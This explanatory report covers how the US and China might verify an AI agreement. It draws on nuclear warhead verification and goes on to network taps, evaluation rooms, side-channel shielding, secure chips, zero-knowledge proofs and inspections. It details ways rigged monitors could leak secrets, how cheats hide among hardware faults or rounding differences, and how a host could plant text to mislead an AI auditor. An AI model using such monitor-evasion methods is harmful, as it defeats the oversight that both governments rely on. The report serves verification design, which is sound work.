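The two sides cannot share readings that are secret. A measurement detailed enough to identify a warhead can also reveal which materials it contains and how they are arranged. An information barrier surrounds the detector and its computer with hardware and rules that let out only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light. This protects the secrets but also hides the data inspectors would normally use to check that the instrument works.

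Designers have tried two approaches. An attribute system checks whether an object has agreed properties, such as more than a certain mass of plutonium. It is easier to negotiate but easier to fool, because the host knows which thresholds a fake has to pass. A template system compares the object with one that both sides accept as genuine. It can catch subtler fakes, but somebody has to obtain a genuine warhead and protect the measurements taken from it.

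The United States, Russia and the IAEA chose attributes for the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. It was meant to let the IAEA verify plutonium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes. Heinonen (2016) explained in the talk *Trilateral Initiative* that the checks had to be credible without spreading weapons secrets, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons.

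American researchers built a system for the initiative that measured gamma rays and neutrons and checked six attributes. Four computers collected the data and a fifth combined them. American laboratories demonstrated their technology to Russian and IAEA specialists, who could see that the measurement was feasible. Calibration was awkward because the parties had to use unclassified material that might be very different from the plutonium they wanted to verify. The initiative ended as relations between the two governments changed, although scientists kept working and demonstrated another prototype in 2009. The governments never used any of this equipment for its intended purpose.

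Britain and Norway began a smaller project in 2007, the first in which a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons jointly developed an information barrier. They swapped roles for an exercise in Norway in June 2009, with the Norwegians as the nuclear-armed host and the British as the inspectors. The first device confirmed the presence of cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for weapons material. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* describes a second device, which tested whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample was above an agreed threshold.

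The two countries published the circuit diagrams and software, and used a fairly simple 8-bit processor. Publication lets anyone look for flaws in the design, but it doesn't prove that the device in the room matches the diagram. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton physicist, told Princeton Engineering (2019) that the British-Norwegian proposal had become too complex. He said designers keep adding features until they have a device that "no one really understands completely". Glaser was promoting a simpler device of his own, but the history supports his point, since other American barriers of the period used Windows XP or programmable chips, whose makers keep some details secret.

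### An Apple computer and 500 loose parts

Glaser's alternative was a home computer from the early 1980s. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) connected a standard gamma-ray detector to an Apple IIe. The computer's 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip, and hobbyists have mapped every one. The processor was also made in the 1970s, before anyone planned to use it in a nuclear inspection, so its makers had no reason to sabotage one.

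The device sorts gamma rays into 12 ranges of energy and compares the counts with a template. For each range it squares the difference between the measured count M and the template count T, then divides by T. It adds up the 12 results:

χ² = Σ (M − T)² ÷ T

Suppose the template count in one range is 10,000. A measured count of 10,100 adds 1 to the total, while 11,000 adds 100, which Kütt and Glaser provisionally chose as the limit for the whole test.

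They used cobalt-60 as the genuine item and made a fake by adding a weak source of caesium-137. In 150 measurements of each, the computer clearly distinguished the two. One measurement would take two to three minutes at the count rate they expect in a real inspection. But they did not test the computer on weapons material. They also still needed a way to confirm that a particular chip was as old or as simple as it appeared, because factories still make the 6502 and a state could order an altered one.

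Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, removed the processor. Their device fires pulses of neutrons at an object. Each type of uranium absorbs neutrons of particular speeds, and slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so the number arriving at certain times shows which type is present. After each pulse, a capacitor charges at a steady rate, and its voltage serves as a clock. The circuit lets detector signals through only while the voltage is within an agreed range, and a row of lights displays how many got through.

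The circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, each large enough to X-ray or cut open, and the raw signals pass through only 15 of them. In tests at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the circuit gave matching results for highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine weapon part, and distinguished it from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The host also placed a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, so that inspectors could compare two objects but not work out the properties of either.

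Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a doctored part in the factory or during shipping, and that they have not worked out how the two sides should check the detector, power supply and cables around the circuit. Their paper also cites related work at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, so researchers in both countries are already studying how to compare warheads without exposing them.

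### Proof by adding up to a known number

An information barrier collects the secret and then hides it. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed never recording the secret. They developed the idea in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Here the claim is that a test object is identical to a genuine warhead.

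Suppose that neutrons pass through the object to three detectors, each of which would count 1,000 with nothing in the way. The host knows how many neutrons a genuine warhead lets through to each detector. It secretly preloads each detector with the missing count, so that each detector's total for a genuine warhead is 1,000.

| Detector | Secret preload | Counts through genuine warhead | Total | Counts through a fake | Total |
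|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 520 | 1,120 |
| 3 | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 |

Inspectors see only the totals. A genuine warhead gives about 1,000 everywhere, a total they could have predicted, so they learn nothing about its design. Chance alone makes a count of 1,000 vary by about √1,000, or 32, so the fake's 1,120 stands out.

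The host could cheat by preloading the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares one set of detectors for the reference warhead and another for the test object, and the inspectors decide which set goes with which. A host that has doctored one set has a 50% chance that the inspectors will pair it with the wrong object. Over five rounds, the chance of catching the host is:

1 − (1/2)^5 ≈ 97%

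A host that cheats also risks exposing its secrets, because the unexpected totals reveal something about how the two objects differ. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) suggests that this risk could deter some attempts to cheat.

Philippe and colleagues tested the method with patterns of steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so there were no electronics for either side to bug. When the test pattern matched the reference, the counts varied randomly around the expected total of 1,191. Reversing the pattern, adding a steel cube or removing one produced obvious differences. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect. A matching object would produce a result as extreme as the one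 from this swap about 1.3% of the time, and they recommended a stricter test or more repetitions for such cases. They used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

Later experiments at MIT used other physical effects to identify materials. The 2019 study of neutron resonances hid the readings behind a filter whose composition only the host knew. The method was meant to protect most of the useful information but not necessarily all of it, so it was not presented as zero-knowledge.

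All these comparisons depend on a genuine reference warhead. Under one proposal, a joint team would arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick a deployed weapon at random, because a state is unlikely to keep fakes on its working missiles. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) calls how to establish a genuine template an open question, because a full answer would need classified knowledge of how a country handles its weapons.

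### What thirty years of work implies for AI

In 2019 Kütt and Glaser concluded that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted information barrier. The host would have to trust the device enough to let it measure secret objects, and inspectors would need high confidence in its answer, perhaps by examining the equipment afterwards. No device had met both conditions. Little has changed since. Kowitt and colleagues write that current techniques cannot rule out undeclared circuits among the millions of transistors in a digital chip, and that some of the chip's features are too small for X-rays to show.

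This does not prove that the problem can't be solved. The main American and Russian treaties limited missiles and bombers without requiring anyone to measure the inside of a warhead, so governments have never had to choose the least bad device by a deadline. Negotiators did agree on the neutron detectors for the SS-25 and, after a dispute, on CargoScan.

But the record counts against any AI agreement that depends on both sides trusting a complicated instrument. Devices that handle a data centre's internal traffic, such as network taps, need fast modern chips, so they can't be built from an Apple IIe or 500 loose parts. Random selection works only when the people who open the device can recognise what is wrong with it. If American inspectors brought such a device to a Chinese site, Chinese engineers could take apart a hundred copies and still not know whether the chips had a hidden function.

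Both sides are more likely to trust simple instruments. Engineers might be able to make a power meter or a door sensor from parts that both sides could examine, much as Kowitt and colleagues did. But inspectors could use these to answer only simple questions.

For harder questions, Cankaya proposes a design that needs no mutually trusted chip. Each country would distrust all foreign chips, even after inspecting them. It would process the same data on its own hardware and compare the results with its rival's. This would be impractical for a warhead, because a host will not let the raw measurements leave its control and two measurements never agree exactly. Digital data are easier to work with, because computers can copy them perfectly and repeat many calculations with the same result. The host would also receive a copy of everything the rival's device sent out, so it could look for smuggled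 data. Both sides would need to trust only a few simple analog parts. Cankaya presents the design as a draft and asks experts to find its mistakes.

AI hosts may also be able to accept more risk than nuclear hosts, because many AI secrets become outdated quickly, while a warhead design can stay useful to an enemy for decades. An adversary could rehearse its attack on its own replica, but it would have to defeat every layer of protection on the real system at once without anyone noticing.

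AI is also harder to inspect for other reasons. A warhead hardly changes, so one template can serve for every weapon of its type, but developers keep changing how they train models, and no template could cover all permitted training. A warhead check takes minutes or hours, whereas a monitor in a data centre would run for months, so a hidden function would have far more time to collect secrets or falsify results.

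A monitor that ran for months would also produce false alarms. A mismatch might come from tampering, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit of memory. Cankaya wants the two countries to learn in advance which faults are common, and to agree on how much more the host must disclose at each stage of an investigation. Otherwise a host that had tampered could blame a fault, and an honest host with a real fault might have to reveal secrets to prove it hadn't tampered.

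## Can AI computing be checked without releasing anything else?

Cankaya's design, published as a draft in June 2026, would let a host show what its chips had done without sending its data to the inspecting side. The data centre would continuously record its traffic in a form that the inspecting side could store but not read. The inspecting side would later pick a few entries at random, and computers inside the host's building would check them against the original data and release only the result.

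### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose the United States is inspecting a Chinese data centre, where a customer asks a model to summarise a contract. The request reaches a group of a few hundred chips through a fibre-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap on the cable copies everything that passes. The tap records only a stream of data packets, so it cannot distinguish the customer's request from the file transfers and administrators' commands in the same stream.

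The tap gathers the packets into groups and computes a hash, a short string of fixed length, for each group. Changing one letter of the contract would change the hash completely, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the contract. Once the American side has the hash, the host has made a cryptographic commitment, because any other data it produced later would not match. The American side receives only hashes at this stage. The host keeps the contract, the answer, and a list of the jobs the hashes belong to.

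Some weeks later, the American side picks a random sample of hashes, and one of them happens to cover the contract. The check then has five steps:

1. The American side sends the chosen hashes into a sealed evaluation room on the host's site.
2. The host supplies the original data and whatever the computers need to repeat the job: the model's weights, the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together.
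3. Separate computers belonging to the host, the inspecting side and a third party confirm that the data match the hashes.
4. Each computer runs the job again to see whether it gets the same answer, and then applies the treaty's rules, for example that the model must be on an approved list.
5. The computers compare their verdicts, and the room releases a verdict only if they agree.

If the check passes, the verdict only needs to repeat the chosen hashes. If the host cannot produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check. A different result on the second run is harder to interpret, because the host may have lied about the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers' results differ from one another, nothing leaves the room and the two governments investigate.

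Using the same sampling formula as for seals and meters, Cankaya calculates that 3,000 checks that found no violations would give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of jobs broke the rules. But on a site with 200,000 chips, 0.1% of the work equals the output of 200 chips.

The greatest danger to the host is in the evaluation room, where an American computer handles the Chinese model's unencrypted weights. The host would probably never let that computer leave, since its memory has held the weights, so the Americans could not take it home to check for Chinese tampering.

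The hashes also need some care, because a hash hides only what a rival cannot guess. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, point out that a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token, the American side could hash the whole vocabulary in advance and look up every word of the answer. Longer passages are much safer. Suppose that a guesser needs to try 1,000 likely choices for each token and can test 200 trillion hashes a second:

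7 tokens: 1,000^7 ÷ (2 × 10^14) = 5 million seconds, or 58 days

10 tokens: 1,000^10 ÷ (2 × 10^14) = 5 × 10^15 seconds, or about 160 million years

The paper therefore recommends that each hash cover at least ten tokens, or a hundred packets. Because each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, a rival could still count the hashes to see how busy the site was and follow the growth of the host's business. The host might hide how busy it really was by adding meaningless traffic, which it would have to declare and store like the rest.

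### How the host checks its rival's devices

The host's engineers cannot rule out hidden functions in the American tap and computer, so under Cankaya's design they monitor everything that enters or leaves the devices.

The main tool is a fibre splitter, which divides the light in one fibre between two others and so gives the host an exact copy of every message the tap sends. The host has the original traffic, so it can compute the same hashes and would notice any extra data. The simplest splitters are fused strands of glass with no electronics, which both sides can examine under a microscope. The tap sends no timestamps, because a tap could hide information in their last digits. Each side instead records when the hashes arrive.

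The American side sends its choice of hashes into the evaluation room over a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. The host also watches the link for any light travelling backwards.

A rigged device could send the correct hashes but hide a message in small variations of the light or in the timing of its pulses. To prevent this, the host's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and sends the data on with a new laser, on its own schedule. The host could alter the hashes at this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the American device, which can compare it with what it sent.

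Cankaya and colleagues add a safeguard for the cables that connect the site to the outside world. Some numbers in network packets must be unpredictable for security, and whoever chooses them could use them to carry a message. The two sides would therefore choose them together. Each commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and a device combines the two by writing 1 where their digits differ and 0 where they match. If one side picks 0110 and the other 1010, the result is 1100. Neither side can steer the result, and both can check that the device used it.

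The three computers in the evaluation room would come from different suppliers, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips that nobody can fully check, so each side would put a small, simple computer in charge of its powerful ones. The small computer would send them the job but not the host's declared answer, so a compromised chip could not pass the test by repeating that answer.

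All of this depends on guards and inspectors making sure nobody swaps a device or runs a cable around the tap. Cankaya suggests the host could insist on inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch one another. The draft leaves open how to securely install and power the evaluation room's computers.

### The bits that still escape

Even a device that can send only an agreed verdict can leak information if one side has rigged it to fail under certain conditions. Suppose the American computer contains a hidden instruction to give a wrong result whenever the Chinese model uses a certain training method. Its result would then differ from those of the other computers, and the room would release nothing. The American side could infer from the missing verdict that the host uses the method, which is one bit of information.

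Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate. Suppose that they carry out 1,000 checks a year and allow 12 unexplained faults. At one bit per fault, a spy would gain 12 bits, enough to single out one of 4,096 possibilities. But a device that can choose which checks to spoil can say more, because the position of each fault also carries information. The number of ways to place 12 faults among 1,000 checks is:

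1,000! ÷ (12! × 988!) ≈ 2 × 10^27, or about 2^91

The same 12 faults could therefore carry about 91 bits. The two sides could bring this back to 12 bits by releasing results once a month, with a single "agreed" or "fault" for the whole batch. But one honest fault would then hold up a month of results.

At 91 bits a year, a 30-kilobyte note on a training method would take about 2,600 years to leak. But a rival that already suspected the host of using the method would need only one bit to confirm it. Requiring both sides to sign any program before the room runs it would give the host some protection against hidden questions. A spy would then have to hide the question in the hardware or in code that the host's reviewers misunderstood.

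False accusations can also leak information. A commenter on the online post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a hypothetical AI auditor that reports a violation whenever it sees a particular training technique. The charge would fail on appeal, but the auditor's makers would have learned that the technique was in use. The commenter suggests using five auditors from five countries and releasing only what a majority of them report.

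Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built and tested a system that limits disclosure in a similar way. An AI auditor reads private files inside a sealed section of a computer and can answer an outsider's questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A choice among four answers carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most:

40 × 2 = 80 bits

Rowstron treated the published code of 21 computer science papers as private and asked about five properties, such as whether the code matched the system the paper described. The auditor could tell the right code from code from a different paper. Each session can release only a limited amount of information, but these amounts add up, and weekly sessions would allow 4,160 bits a year. The auditing system also relies on the maker of the sealed hardware. For harder questions, it could send material to an outside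 company's AI model, which exposed some of the private code to that company. A host could also plant text in its files to mislead the auditor, and Rowstron's main answer is a tamper-proof record that would reveal this afterwards.

Rowstron's test and the study of six verification tasks that Daley cites come closest to measuring how little a check needs to disclose, but both covered only narrow tasks.

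### Would the fear of exposure deter a spy?

Cankaya's design does not have to make cheating or spying impossible. It relies on the covert-adversary model, which the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell introduced. Such an adversary holds back as long as:

probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from succeeding

Spot checks work fairly well against a host that cheats. A forbidden model is of little use unless it runs many jobs, and the inspecting side may pick any of them to check. The more the host cheats, the more likely it is to be caught, and it could then lose the whole agreement.

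Spying is harder to deter. A spy may need to succeed only once, and the host cannot take a secret back. The penalties have also been lighter. Under the INF Treaty, the host would normally have sent an offending inspector home. The American officials who used UNSCOM's cameras to spy also thought they were unlikely to be caught.

Faults in the equipment weaken the deterrent further, because the spy can blame them. Suppose that a secret is worth 10 to the spy's government and exposure would cost it 40. Detection then has to be more than 25% likely to deter it. If the host notices 90% of attempts but can show that they were deliberate in only 20% of those cases, the probability that matters is:

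0.9 × 0.2 = 18%

The attempt is therefore worth the risk, and there would be many real faults to hide it among. From the failure rate in one of Meta's training runs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Readers of Cankaya's draft raised the same problem about cheating, arguing that AI programs checking for forbidden uses would produce many false alarms, and that a cheat could hide among these until the inspectors learned to ignore them. One reader called this the least developed part of the proposal, and the draft leaves the procedure for investigating faults unsettled because it considers the question partly political.

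Deterrence should work best against the theft of weights, because a device would have to transmit for a long time through channels the host was watching. It should work less well against a device that leaks one valuable fact and then operates as it should.

### Keeping signals inside the walls

Watching the cables achieves little if a device can send data by radio or through the power supply. MIRI's survey of side channels starts from a formula that limits every such path, however clever the adversary:

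C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the highest possible data rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency range in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A defender can lower C by weakening the signal or adding noise. To hold a channel 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second:

1,000 = 10^9 × log₂(1 + S/N)

S/N = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 7 × 10^−7

The signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or 62 decibels below it, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten.

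MIRI proposes several layers of defence for each group of racks. A metal enclosure and metal sheets between the racks block radio waves, while cables, air and cooling water enter through bent ducts. Filters clean the power lines, and gaps or earthing stop metal parts from carrying signals out. Transmitters inside the enclosure fill it with random noise. Sensors check for unexpected signals, either during short pauses in the noise or by subtracting noise with a known pattern. Inspectors also look for hidden transmitters and take some equipment apart. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by about 100 decibels, which is encouraging, but the final ratio of signal to noise also depends on the signal's original strength.

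MIRI chose the limit of about a kilobit per second to stop a host from running secret jobs and getting the results out. The limit is far too loose to protect the host's own secrets, because a 30-kilobyte note could leak in four minutes. Cankaya acknowledges that in the evaluation room "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential". Limiting the same channel to one bit a day would require a signal about 141 decibels below the noise. The host can afford much stronger shielding for the evaluation room, because it might hold only three racks. The taps are harder to protect, since they also receive unencrypted data and a large site would need many of them.

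### What engineers have built and measured

Nobody has built Cankaya's complete system. The device that would clean and fingerprint the traffic exists as a design and a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips could send out 40 gigabytes per second, about 8,000 times faster, and argue that existing hardware could reach that speed. Other researchers have built a device that removes hidden messages from packets at 100 gigabits per second, and the operator of the German stock exchange has used 60 specialised devices to record trading traffic. These examples are good evidence that the speed is achievable, but weaker evidence that the system would be secure, because the owners of those devices did not have to share them with a rival state.

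The cost estimates are also calculations, but fairly cautious ones. The host would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, or less than 1% of the cost of such a site. Storing the data more efficiently could cut this by a factor of a hundred or more. Security is a bigger worry than cost, because the archive would contain a year of customers' conversations, so the verification system would give foreign spies a new target.

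Repeating a job exactly is harder than it sounds. Computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different answer. If the evaluation room tolerated small differences, a cheating host could use them to carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the total is:

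200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a host could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Reproducing the original answer exactly would prevent this. Cankaya has done so in software for a model with 4 billion parameters, and DeepSeek has published software that gives repeatable results for its V4 model. Exact reproduction therefore looks feasible for models in use.

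Training is harder to check. One reader of the draft objected that each step depends on the state left by earlier steps, so inspectors could not easily check a few steps at random. Replying to a different reader, Cankaya suggested starting with models in use and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. This leaves a large gap in any agreement whose main purpose is to limit training. Cankaya also agreed with a reader that the design needs a separate way to find data centres the inspecting side does not know about.

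Memory checks might supplement the taps. Inspectors would have the host fill a chip's memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it without warning. A quick, correct reply would show that no hidden job was using the space. Cankaya expects the check to take tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of racks and hours for its storage drives. The first experiments are at an early stage.

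Researchers have measured more with simple instruments, which both sides might find easier to trust. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a program that learned to recognise AI training using more than 100 hours of readings from chips' built-in sensors. The readings covered 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, as well as 40 jobs that ran finished models and 19 unrelated to AI. But *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) warns that the host's software reads these sensors, so a cheating host could invent readings or replay old ones.

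An outside sensor avoids that problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current feeding an Nvidia H200, a widely used AI chip. The recordings include training hidden inside declared work for customers. A current sensor captures much less of the host's data than a network tap does, but it also gives inspectors much less information about which model is running or what it is doing.

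### Secure chips

The most obvious alternative is to build the checks into the AI chips. The sealed mode of some current chips already produces a signed statement of which program is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this technology as "near-term" for checking models in use, and estimates that companies could meet a legal requirement for it within two or three years. The technology would suit a government regulating its own companies, but rivals would all have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Scher and Thiergart's doubts about how well current chips would withstand a state's attacks would also still apply.

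In *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose new chips with what they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A small guarantee processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. It could report what the chip had done or block forbidden work. If two blocs could not agree on one design, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless both gave the same output. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an illustration, that duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%.

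The duplicate processors would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, or two nested enclosures. Both blocs would also have to supervise the factories and test some of the finished devices. If inspectors test one device in 1,000 and an adversary has altered 1,000 of them, the chance of catching at least one is about 63%. If the adversary has altered only one, the chance is 0.1%, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one might be enough to steal a powerful model. A host would also fear that a hidden flaw in the processor might let its rival switch off its chips.

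Secure chips could reduce the number of foreign devices and visitors in data centres. But they would move much of the inspection to chip factories, which also hold secrets, and would not help with chips already in use.

### A jointly verified data centre

One option associated with Harack and colleagues is a jointly verified data centre. Both sides would check the building and its equipment from the start, then use it to rerun samples of each other's work. They could guard this one site more closely than they could guard an evaluation room in every data centre, and they could design it without hidden cables or unexplained equipment.

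The host would have to send its code, data and weights to a shared evaluation site, at least in encrypted form. Cankaya would rather keep them in the host's own building, but accepts that fewer evaluation sites would mean fewer places where something could leak. A breach at a shared site would be worse, though, because it might expose the secrets of every company that had sent work there.

Watching the construction would not solve the problem of the chips, which would still have been made elsewhere. The two sides could avoid this by each bringing its own computers and comparing results, which would make the site a larger version of Cankaya's evaluation room. Building the site in either side's country would put it under the control of that country's police and power companies, while building it in a third country would involve another intelligence service.

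### Zero-knowledge proofs

A mathematical proof could remove the need for the rival's computer in the host's building. The zero-knowledge method for warheads used neutron counts, but the versions for AI use cryptography. The host computes a proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, and the rival checks it without seeing the model's weights.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes three kinds of proof. The first covers a model's answers. The second covers each step of training or later adjustment, and the proofs for these steps can be combined into a single certificate. The third proves a property of the training, such as that a saved model reaches a claimed score on data the auditor chose.

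The main obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. That is far too slow to check every request but may be fast enough to check a sample. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the inspecting side could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computing time, but this extrapolates from tests on much smaller models.

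Secrecy is not complete either. Standard systems hide the weights but require the host to reveal the model's design, such as the number of layers, which may itself be an algorithmic secret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for commercial language models, aims to hide the design as well, along with private instructions and reasoning. It also aims to prove the computation the chips actually performed, whereas many earlier systems prove a whole-number version that can give slightly different answers.

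A proof about one request also does not show what else the chips were doing. The host could prove every declared job honestly and run forbidden ones alongside them. Inspectors would still need taps or some other way to account for the chips' time.

| Approach | Built or measured so far | Likely cost | What each side must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps and evaluation room | Separate parts and a simulation; the complete system is only a design | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% | Its own computers, simple optical parts and the guards |
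| Secure chips | Sealed modes are on sale; jointly trusted chips are only a proposal | 5–10% extra in Aarne and Petrie's illustration | The enclosure, the factories and at least one chip supplier |
| Jointly verified data centre | Only a proposal | A dedicated building and secure links to it | The site, its guards and either the chips or its own computers |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes of one chip's time per sampled request | The mathematics, the software and a complete record of the jobs |

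Some treaty rules would also call for judgement. A computer can confirm that a model is on an approved list, but someone may have to decide whether a new kind of experiment counts as forbidden research. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, proved that checks relying on outside judgement or experiments cannot in general keep the underlying data secret. In one of their examples, a buyer who wants to test a new drug independently needs a sample, which reveals the molecule's structure.

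They also found a way for the host to prove that it received a favourable answer without showing the inspecting side what it submitted. The person or laboratory that gives the judgement signs each answer cryptographically. The expert who signs still sees everything the host submits and could leak it or be bribed. The United States and China would have to find experts who understand the most advanced AI research and whom both governments trust to read it.

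## What rules are proposed for inspectors, visits and data requests at AI sites?

Until the equipment is ready, inspectors will have to do more of the work themselves. Scher and Thiergart point out that access, such as visits to data centres, can often replace immature technology. An early agreement would therefore probably send more foreign inspectors into AI sites than a later one, and the hosts would have little practice in handling them.

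The table lists the main proposals in order of access, from the least to the most.

| Access | What it can establish | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power data and supply records | Where large sites are and who bought the chips | Locations, sizes and suppliers |
| Checks at the perimeter | Whether hardware leaves, and roughly how busy the site is | Deliveries, power use and staff movements |
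| Scheduled visits | The number of chips and how the host has wired them | Layout, cooling and guard routines |
| Short-notice visits | The state of a site that the host had little time to prepare | The same, plus anything the host had no time to cover |
| Resident auditors | Whether the work changes between visits | Projects, working habits and possible recruits |
| Interviews | Leads on hidden sites and forbidden research | What the staff know, and who knows it |
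| Review of code | Which methods a training run uses | Algorithmic secrets |

### What a rival can find from outside

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its cooling equipment makes it identifiable, because few buildings of that size need so much. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as ordinary buildings, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

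This estimate assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Whether 10,000 chips is small enough depends on what an agreement forbids. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, a site at the edge of visibility would reach that limit in:

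10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15) = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

Supply records can help where satellites fail. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. Governments can also search customs and bank records, but Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, warn that a cheat could buy through shell companies or use older chips. It could also put the data centre inside a power plant, or build it underground and pump the waste heat into a lake.

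These methods expose little beyond what a rival could learn anyway. Sales records are the most sensitive, because they show who a chip maker's customers are. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of these records instead of the full set. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) recommends a shared database of news, research papers and company announcements, modelled on one that the IAEA updates twice a day. Researchers could build it without any state's consent.

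Krawec also describes confidential inventories that would list a data centre's chips, memory, storage, network hardware and cooling systems. A host might reasonably leave out the cooling systems, since inspectors don't need that information to count chips and a saboteur would find it useful.

### Gates, halls and surprise visits

Inspectors could measure a site's power use, heat and network traffic at the perimeter. Scher and colleagues think these readings would give clues about what the chips were doing, but not enough assurance on their own.

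Inspectors would use scheduled visits mainly to check states' declarations. Under the draft agreement, each state would register every cluster bigger than 16 H100 chips within 120 days and update the list at least every 90 days. The list would include locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Checking it is a narrow task that gives inspectors little reason to ask how the site works.

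When a violation is suspected, the draft gives the host 24 hours to let inspectors in. While they wait, the foreign officials may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft would therefore let inspectors catch an employee carrying a model out of the site. These searches also create a counterintelligence risk, because employees carry phones and papers unrelated to the suspected violation. A host could reduce this risk by having its own guards search people while the foreign officials watch.

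Scher goes further and considers international search warrants for buildings, files and computers, perhaps approved by a judge the host had agreed to. Research leaves records, so a search could produce strong evidence. But a researcher's laptop might contain years of unrelated work, so a host would want its own technicians to extract the relevant files while inspectors watched.

### Auditors who stay and staff who talk

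Resident auditors could notice changes that a visitor would miss. Scher and colleagues want American and Chinese auditors only in selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. They note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. That is a good precedent for hosting resident inspectors, but a poor guide to the risk of espionage, because those inspectors work for the plant's own government.

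A host could give resident auditors a separate office, rotate them every few months and bar them from social contact with researchers. Rotation would make recruitment harder, but it would also expose the laboratory to more foreigners, and each new auditor would need time to learn what was normal there.

Interviews need almost no technology. Baker and colleagues list them among six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, alongside whistleblowers, national intelligence and three kinds of technical monitoring. Their main uncertainty is whether people who take part in a violation can lie undetected. Polygraphs might prompt further questions, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

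The draft agreement would let a researcher's home government oversee the interview. Its observer could stop a foreign officer from asking about unrelated methods or offering the researcher a job. But the observer would also frighten an employee who wanted to report a violation. Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest regular interviews because a government might otherwise prevent employees from contacting inspectors. One compromise would be for a neutral official to conduct the interview in private, using questions that both sides had approved.

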